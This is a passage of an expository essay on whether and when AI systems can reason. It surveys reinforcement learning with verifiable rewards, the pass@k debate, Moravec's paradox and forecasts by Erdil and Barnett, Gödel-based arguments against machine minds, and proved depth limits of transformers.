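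If only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt's advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

A reward that ignores the reasoning steps should still improve them on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains end in the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. In a large group, the sound chains then have an average advantage of about +0.97 and the flawed ones about −0.24. Some flawed chains still get a reward, but they become less common as training goes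 on. The proof does not cover subjects where the model's bad arguments reach the right answer as often as its good ones.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this training directly to its base model, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, more than five million in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students whose answers are whole numbers, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. An earlier version of DeepSeek's report gave the final score as 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes that figure.

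The chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had asked for longer ones. The model began to write "wait" much more often and to go back over its earlier steps. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain, and its chains were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore made the released model, R1, by starting from a few thousand readable examples and alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest.

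Other groups published their own versions within months. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes runs of 16,000 hours of processor time on a fairly small model, and uses the first half of each run to predict the second. The AIME score is now out of date, since later models have gone on to Olympiad problems and open research questions.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that networks can learn to handle symbols. It has no symbolic module, and DeepSeek gave it no human solutions to copy at this stage of training. Rule-based software did mark every answer in training, which a defender of symbolic AI could raise as an objection. But the software only marked answers right or wrong, and the model did not have it during the contest.

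### Why longer thinking helps

A longer chain of thought gives a model more computation and also lets it detect a mistake and start again, which it cannot do if its first token has to be the answer.

Developers can also use tokens on several separate attempts at the same problem. R1-Zero's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from a group of attempts. Suppose a model gets the right number in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. The right number will usually win the vote, although most attempts are wrong. Voting lowers accuracy on problems where the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

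*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) plots the share of competitive programming problems a model solves against the total tokens it spends, for up to 256 attempts per problem. At the end of the curve, the fully trained model solves about 73%. Two earlier stages of the same model solve between 57% and 59%, and they stay below it at every budget. The plot counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes, so using the answers would require a way to identify the correct one. It also measures the benefit of more attempts, not of a longer chain of reasoning. DeepSeek's plots show R1-Zero's chains getting longer as its scores rise, but its weights were changing throughout, so the plots can't separate the effect of length from that of training.

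### What the base model could already do

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already sometimes produces. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University examined whether it adds any ability at all. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

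This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Training can therefore raise the average pass@1 on a test while lowering the average pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of a test's two problems 5% of the time, and training might raise the first to 90% and lower the second to zero. Pass@1 would then rise from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

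Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. These are the results for a base model with 7 billion weights, trained on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Problems | Attempts | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 42.5% |
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
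| Omni-MATH, held back | 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 28.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held back | 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, an easier set | 1 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| MATH500, an easier set | 256 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

With more attempts, the base model catches up with the trained one and usually overtakes it, though not at every point on the easier set. In another comparison, on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, a base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model find its good solutions more often but does not give it new ones. They found that distillation, in which a small model learns from chains of thought written by a stronger one, does help the small model solve more problems at every number of attempts. So the small model was able to learn more than reinforcement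 learning had taught it.

Hinton's comparison with AlphaZero may fail. A game program can start from random play and explore because each position offers a limited number of moves. There are so many possible texts that a language model has to stay close to what pretraining made likely, or it will produce nonsense and earn no reward.

The finding weakens Hinton's claim less than it weakens the claim that reinforcement learning creates reasoning. If a base model can already produce a valid solution to a contest problem, it learned to do so from predicting text, as Hinton claimed. But this would also mean that the ability stays within reach of what people have written, which fits Steven Byrnes's complaint that language models inherit their concepts.

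### Lucky answers

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for right answers that come from bad reasoning. A base model given a thousand attempts at a question with a whole-number answer can get it right by chance. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct, and used another language model to judge the chains. By this standard, a trained model with 32 billion weights scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

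Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem and read some chains themselves. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved, they found at least one correct chain. They also print one of the base model's successes on the AIME as an example of a correct chain. The problem describes a town of 900 people, where 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade, and everybody owns candy hearts. If 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

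Adding up the owners of each item and subtracting the repeat counts gives 2,024 − 437 − (2 × 234) − 3X = 900, so X = 73. The base model first gets a negative number of people, rejects it as impossible, and starts again. On its last try it sets up the right equation but makes two arithmetic errors. It totals the owners as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too small, so the errors cancel and the model arrives at 73.

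One chain can't settle the question, and the other one that Yue and colleagues print is sound. But if careful readers can accept a chain like this, a language model judging thousands of them will probably accept some too, so neither side's check is fully reliable. Programming gives clearer evidence, because wrong code seldom passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the base models caught up on coding problems too, but Wen and colleagues cite another group's coding results in which the gap persisted.

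### Longer runs and harder problems

The longest run in the table above used fewer than half a million attempts, while R1-Zero's training used more than five million. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the outcome. According to Wen and colleagues, other researchers had already suggested that such experiments stop too early and stay within one subject.

More training on the same problems seems to reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on one set of mathematics problems for 20 rounds. Between the fifth round and the last, its average pass@1 on two other tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

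They trace the loss to problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is nearly 100%, and further training on that problem can only make the model repeat its most common solution, while it loses less common solutions that other problems need. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that a higher pass@1 can hide the loss of problems that the base model sometimes solved, though only in one family of models.

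Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with the group-relative rule would learn nothing from such problems, so the experiment needs a reward that directly penalizes wrong answers. Its result is the best evidence that the decline Yue and colleagues measured comes from how developers usually run the training, and that reinforcement learning can also add solutions.

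Results outside contest mathematics are often more favourable. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model with 27 billion weights to turn descriptions of programs into conditions that a computer can check. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed on one that the earlier version had solved. The programming curve described above shows a similar gap. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers, did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen.

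Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacks an ability. The comparisons in *AuXSpec* and in the programming work are more demanding, but they start from models already given other training on examples, which may have narrowed what the models could do. The gap in *AuXSpec* was also still closing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

On easier material, the gains look more like better access to what a model already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning helps models recall facts, but that the advantage shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a model with a billion weights on school arithmetic. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% over 256 attempts. They conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start,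 although the rise at 256 attempts is slight evidence against this by Yue and colleagues' measure.

### Reliability and ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The chance of completing a long chain of steps is roughly the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is around 0.4%. If its accuracy rises to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. The model can now solve a problem that it could not solve before in any realistic number of tries, without having learned any new kind of step.

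Training on short problems can bring about this improvement even if the model never solves a long one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a theoretical limit: no method of this type can make progress if the base model produces no correct answers. That limit applies to a training set on which the model always fails, so developers can avoid it by starting with easier problems. The survey interprets the evidence as showing that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

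For a task of many dependent steps, then, there is no sharp line between training that adds ability and training that adds only reliability. Rafael Harth doubted that language models could string together many steps before a mistake spoiled the chain, and making each step more reliable would allow longer chains. More reliability would not help with a problem that needs a kind of step the model never takes, such as inventing a concept missing from its training text. Pass@k cannot easily show whether a model does this, because the tests consist of problems people have already solved using existing concepts.

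## The case that reasoning comes early and everyday skills come late

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had built a camera-guided robot, thought perception was much harder for machines than reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, wanted machines to perceive first and reason later. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. People call this Moravec's paradox, and some infer from it that AI will automate scientific research before it can fold clothes.

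### Moravec's explanation

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec recalls that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks. When programmed to reason, they matched one human beginner at a very narrow task, but when programmed to control a camera and an arm, they took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and often failed.

Moravec explained the difference by evolution. Our ancestors perceived and moved for hundreds of millions of years while natural selection improved their nervous systems. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, so it seems hard to them, but he believed it is not especially hard in itself.

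Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) illustrates this with a clerk doing sums. Missing one digit can spoil her whole calculation, whereas a gatherer who drops a berry loses almost nothing. To concentrate, she has to ignore the noise in the corridor and the feel of her chair, the kinds of sensations her ancestors had to notice to survive. Addition needs so little information that a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator did it better than she can.

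Vision needs far more computing power. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and movement, and estimated that it does the work of a billion computer instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. The personal computers of 2000 were about a million times too slow to match that. This suggests a simpler explanation, that machines could not see because they lacked the computing power. If so, the problem should shrink as computers get faster.

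Moravec expected narrow, formal reasoning to come early and human-level reasoning about everyday life to come last. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he named "common sense reasoning", seeing and hearing as the hardest things to automate. In 2000 he still expected reasoning programs to lack broad common sense for decades. He imagined successive generations of robots with the mental powers of lizards, then mammals, then small primates. Only the generation after those would reason abstractly about the world.

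### The brain as a trained network

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave the argument its most detailed modern form in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil thinks that Moravec's explanation is partly right but that the age of a skill can't be all that matters, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

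Erdil starts by asking how much evolution could have built into the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one corresponds to a weight in a neural network and takes one byte to store, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes 750 megabytes in total, though Erdil gives the size as 400 megabytes. By either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's weights.

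Erdil concludes that the genome can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that people must learn the rest during their lives. This changes Moravec's account, in which the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience of the world. In Erdil's version, evolution found a very good method for learning to see but could not pass on most of what an animal learns by using it. But a short program can generate a large and orderly structure, so the argument doesn't show that little is inborn. A foal walks within hours of birth, so a genome can evidently supply much motor skill.

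If people learn most of what they know, the right comparison for training a network is one human life so far, and Erdil estimates how much computation that involves:

- The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second.
- If each firing counts as roughly one operation, the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second.
- Thirty years is 30 × 365 × 24 × 3,600 seconds, or about 10^9.
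- By the age of 30, a brain has therefore performed between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation per second, which is based on the retina, is at the bottom of the range. For the lifetime total, Erdil (2025) uses 10^24 in *What AI can currently do is not the story* and says that the largest AI training runs passed it around 2023. Leading models also learn from far more data than any person does. Epoch attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms, so if machines have at least as much computing power and data as the brain and still do worse at a task, the brain must have a better algorithm for it.

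This inference depends on the estimate of how much computation a synapse does. If one firing does the work of a thousand simple operations, the brain's total rises to between 10^26 and 10^28, and machines may only have lacked enough computing power. Moravec similarly cautioned that his own figure might rise a lot if a machine had to imitate each neuron.

### Which tasks should fall first

Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do, so the brain's algorithms aren't better at everything. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are evolutionarily old and made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brought little benefit while the rest of the species was bad at it. The kind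 of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have improved it much.

Erdil uses the differences between people as a rough measure of how far selection has optimised an ability. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, because selection has removed such differences, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, so they think chess is harder than walking. Erdil's forecasting rule is that the wider the gap between a typical person and the best performer, given equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task.

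In a 2025 conversation, Erdil and Barnett, two Epoch researchers who disagreed about how soon AI would transform the economy, estimated that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency, taken together, to go from club player to world champion. Barnett contrasted chess with assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do but few do brilliantly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the chess figure describes programs and nobody has measured furniture assembly on the same scale.

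Erdil's rule puts these kinds of work first:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management, although he expects managers to keep their posts for social and legal reasons

He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs don't demand complex perception or movement, so he does not expect the same for them.

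His estimate of how long the remaining skills will take is much less certain. He estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's learning method. AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025, and he expected that total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, that growth gives a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding an equally good method. He halves this to 10% to account for doubts about the model, but says the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. In the conversation with Barnett, he guessed that a system able to do any remote job was about 30 years away.

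Erdil calls his picture speculative, and image recognition doesn't fit it well. Networks could recognise objects about a decade before ChatGPT, but sight is among the oldest and most useful animal skills, so judging by evolution alone, we would expect machines to have learned language first. Erdil's rule also includes data, and researchers had large collections of labelled photographs by then. But if data can outweigh hundreds of millions of years of selection, it may matter more than evolution in his other predictions too.

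### Theorems before office work

Barnett (2025) had reached a similar forecast, mainly from the way developers train reasoning models. In *The promise of reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI on 28 February 2025, he predicted that AI will become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", which are abstract tasks with answers that are easy to check. He guessed that within three years AI would probably outdo the best mathematicians at proving theorems. He expected reliable agents for operating a computer to come significantly later, but gave no date.

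Barnett defined the mathematical half as a test in which an AI receives an arbitrary mathematical statement and has 30 days to prove or disprove it. He gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would succeed at a higher average rate than any individual mathematician. Solving one famous problem, as OpenAI's model did in May 2026, does not meet this standard. A fair test would also need an agreed sample of statements, because "arbitrary" ones could include many that are trivial and many that nobody can settle.

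Barnett's main reason is that feedback is easier to get for reasoning than for everyday physical skills. A proof checker can mark a model's proofs automatically, and the model can write many at once. A robot arm learning to load a dishwasher may need several minutes for each attempt. At three minutes each, one arm would need about 30 years to make as many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in training. A company could use a thousand arms or a simulator, but the arms cost money and the simulator has to resemble a real kitchen.

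His other condition is that the model's training text contains plenty of relevant information. He thinks video editing meets neither condition. Manuals explain which buttons to press, but little text describes how a good editor decides where to cut, and judging a single cut requires slow and expensive human attention. He expects most economically valuable work to be like this, including much of the work done entirely on a computer.

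In their conversation, Erdil and Barnett give examples from early 2025. Anthropic's model Claude took around 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, although its training text included many guides to the game. When Barnett asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to do routine tasks, it kept rereading the same pages.

Erdil also described a puzzle in which a model has a directory of perhaps 16 numbered files. One contains a password and the others are empty, and each command costs a dollar. The model also learns that if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. The model should open the last file first, but even reasoning models opened files at random until they found the password.

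Solving this puzzle requires no vision or movement, and only a few steps that build on each other. Erdil thought it was closer than contest mathematics to the reasoning people do at work, where they often have to notice a problem before they can solve it. The models of early 2025 could therefore be excellent at reasoning through exam problems but poor at much easier reasoning in the middle of a task. If so, part of reasoning comes late, as everyday skills do.

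### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people should stop using the paradox to make predictions. Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) presents his January 2026 critique under the subtitle "neither true nor useful". In the full essay, on AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. He sketches such a chart and divides it into four parts:

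| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring an image's brightness; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and AI, and serious researchers mostly avoid tasks on which nobody makes progress. They work on football because people show that it is possible, and on web search because it is so useful. If a chart divided 100 tasks equally into four groups, according to whether they were easy or hard for people and for AI, difficulty for people would not predict difficulty for AI. But if researchers left out the tasks that were easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 would show a perfect inverse relationship, entirely because of that selection.

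Five years before Moravec's book, Allen Newell, who helped build Logic Theorist, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals are very difficult (Newell 1983). He traced this myth to a split between researchers who wrote symbolic programs for games and proofs and engineers who worked on pattern recognition. Each group chose the tasks that suited its tools, and the symbolic researchers thought recognition was intellectually trivial.

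Narayanan also rejects the evidence that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that solved problems like stacking blocks in a given order. Such programs work in closed domains such as chess, where people can write down all the rules in advance. They quickly go wrong in open domains such as law or scientific research, because reasoning there depends on common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves count as hard for machines.

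Narayanan suspects there may be no single skill called reasoning. AI can practise chess by playing millions of games and learning at once who won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which are good. In medicine, it can't reason far beyond what anyone has discovered. These limits apply to people as well, and he thinks they explain more than evolution does.

Narayanan's last example is computer vision, which people once cited as proof of the paradox. Its breakthrough around 2012 combined ideas mostly from the 1980s with a new source of computing power, graphics processors. He warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly, so a theory about evolution is not a good reason for plumbers to think their jobs are safe.

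### How much of the paradox survives

People still state the paradox as fact. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists chess and mathematics as easy for computers, and grasping objects, socialising and recognising emotions as hard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) repeats the evolutionary explanation, saying that people find chess hard because their survival never depended on it. Neither paper answers Narayanan's point about selection.

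A reader commenting under his essay explains the early successes differently. The reader argues that people invented formal systems by removing the world's noise and ambiguity, then built computers on the same formal principles, so the two suit each other. This supports Narayanan on closed domains, but it also implies that formal reasoning really was easier for those machines than sight.

Erdil's version avoids part of the criticism because it does not require tasks that are easy for people to be hard for machines, or the reverse. Noughts and crosses is easy for both, which contradicts the slogan, but the game is a recent invention, so Erdil would expect machines to manage it. Share prices are also consistent with his version, since people did not evolve a good algorithm for predicting them. Measuring brightness is a better counterexample, because animals have long been sensitive to light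 and a computer only has to average some numbers.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) is the broadest attempt to apply Erdil's ideas, but it doesn't test them. It scores 19,000 job tasks from an American government database on four factors: differences in human performance, available data, knowledge that is hard to put into words, and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, science and technical jobs came out as the most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance jobs as the least. Language models supplied all the ratings, and nobody checked whether AI could do the tasks. Schaal notes that the results match Erdil's predictions, but he built the index from Erdil's theory, so the results could hardly have differed much from the predictions.

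There is no good evidence, then, that the paradox holds for all tasks. It may not be testable either, because anyone can add easy or impossible tasks to the list, so the result would depend on who drew it up. Barnett's narrower claim is much stronger. Before training a model on a task, researchers can establish whether it has plenty of relevant text and a verifier that is easy to run, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a clear reason why these should help. Narayanan also proposes the lack of verifiers as a limit, so he and Barnett agree about much of what should be difficult for AI.

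Under the narrower claim, some everyday skills could come early and some kinds of reasoning late. Moving objects in an accurate simulator is easy to check, so a machine might learn it early despite its long evolutionary history. Running a company well is a recent skill that varies enormously between people, so by Erdil's rule machines should learn much of it early. But it is hard to check, because the results take years to appear and have many causes.

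Barnett and Narayanan differ most on legal argument. Barnett thought it plausible that reasoning models would greatly improve legal writing, because people can often recognise a strong argument that they cannot formally verify, and another language model might learn to do the same. Narayanan doubts that such feedback can be accurate enough. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge because models might learn to exploit it, which supports him to some extent. A judge that models could not learn to exploit would move many open-ended subjects into Barnett's category.

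## What logic and the theory of computation rule out

Most arguments for expecting reasoning early or late rest on what machines have done so far. A few sceptics claim to have mathematical proofs that machines cannot reason at human level, which no later model could overturn. The philosopher J.R. Lucas published the most ambitious of these in 1961, and it applies to every computer.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

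A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a computer to check any proof that uses them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any such system S that covers basic arithmetic, one can construct a "Gödel sentence" G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

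Lucas's argument, which *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a person's mind is a machine. It has a definite set of starting assumptions and operations, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce G.
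3. The person can see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so her mind is not that machine.
5. The same argument works against any other machine that somebody proposes.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's proof shows the person only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that S is consistent. If she is the machine, that means knowing that she herself is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So she may be in the same position as the machine, or she may be inconsistent, in which case step 2 does not apply to her.

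Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop when they notice them. An inconsistent system, he argued, would prove everything, and people do not believe everything. But a machine need not draw every conclusion that follows from its assumptions, and a contradiction can stay hidden. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour map theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error.

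The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that constructing G requires a thorough understanding of S, and that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. People might then be machines that cannot find their own Gödel sentences. Lucas replied that computers and other mathematicians could help with the search.

In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose tried to derive a contradiction directly. Suppose a system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But by assumption I am F′, and F′ cannot prove that sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest point is the claim to know one's own soundness, which he argues leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose replied that mathematicians can make mistakes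 as long as their "unassailable" results are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found that term far too vague.

Raatikainen rejects Lucas's argument and lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among others who have argued that it is flawed. Even a successful version would have little bearing on whether a machine could reason at human level as measured by a test. Lucas claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect, so the machine might still match mathematicians on every problem they actually work on.

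### Simulating a brain

The best argument that machines can reason at human level starts from the brain, a physical system that already reasons. If a computer can calculate the brain's behaviour accurately enough, it can calculate what a person would write when given a problem. A proof produced this way would be a real proof that anyone could check, even though a simulated storm produces no real rain.

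Penrose has to reject the premise about calculation. He thinks consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and on undiscovered physical laws that no computer could calculate. Stanley Klein objects that the brain is too warm for quantum effects to matter much before a neuron fires, and that Penrose treats the firing itself as classical. Chalmers and McDermott say that readers who don't accept the Gödel argument have little reason to accept the physics.

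In 1983 the philosopher Boyer argued more simply that any person produces a finite amount of output in a lifetime, so a machine could store it all. This does not show that a machine can reason, because replaying stored answers is not reasoning by most definitions. Lucas also objected that the question is what a living person could still do. The simulation argument avoids this objection because the simulated brain would also respond to questions that the real one never faced.

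The simulation argument makes it very likely that some machine could reason as well as people do. It doesn't show that building one is practical, since simulating every molecule would take vastly more computation than the brain performs, by the estimates Moravec and Erdil used. It also leaves open whether a transformer, which is nothing like a simulated brain, could reason that well.

### Why one pass is shallow

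Some limits on transformers have been proved. Each layer of a transformer updates the vectors for all its tokens at once. To update one vector, the layer can draw on those of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Layer 7's output can feed into layer 8 but cannot go back to layer 3. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 sequential rounds of computation before it must produce a token, whether its input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

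Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates that each take in some bits and put out one, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under two conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

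The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and also majority gates, which put out 1 if most of their inputs are 1.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0, if the numbers inside it have about log n bits for an input of length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. The circuit needs majority gates because attention has to average over as many as n numbers.

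TC0 includes nontrivial problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up a long list of them. It seems to exclude problems whose steps have to happen one after another.

### Five cups

Put five cups labelled A to E in a row and swap them two at a time:

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
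| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Cup A ends in position 5. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, it would end in position 3, so the order matters. A light switch is much easier to track. To find out whether it is on after 1,000 instructions, a circuit only has to count the flips, which it can do in a few layers.

A network can track the cups faster by combining swaps in pairs than by following them one at a time. It combines the first swap with the second into a single rearrangement, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. It then combines the results in pairs, and repeats until one rearrangement is left. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. But each round depends on the one before, and the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps. A network with a fixed number of layers that uses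 this method will therefore run out of layers if the sequence of swaps is long enough.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain why even a cleverer method is very unlikely to work with the same number of layers for every length. The class NC1 contains problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that rearranging five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a shallow circuit can translate all the others into it. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore give one for everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think they are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer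 can solve in polynomial time.

So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer cannot track the cups in one pass for arbitrarily long sequences. This result requires at least five cups, because rearrangements of four break down into simpler stages that a circuit can handle by counting. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also treats five or more objects as the hard case. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more moving objects in video is at least as hard as the cup problem. Merrill and colleagues show that more useful tasks contain the same problem, such as running computer code or following a chess game when each move gives only the starting and finishing squares.

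Experiments on small networks agree with the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Networks that had to answer immediately usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the task, but a single-layer recurrent network did. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward, so it performs one round of computation for each rearrangement.

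The weakness therefore comes from the transformer's design, not from neural networks in general. Transformers have it because they process all their tokens in parallel, which also makes them practical to train on enormous amounts of text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any network built for training on that scale will have similar limits.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the limit. The model writes "C B A D E" after the first swap, reads that together with the second swap, and writes "C B E D A". Each pass has to perform only one swap, which a shallow network can do. The written tokens enter the network at the first layer, so each pass can use all the layers.

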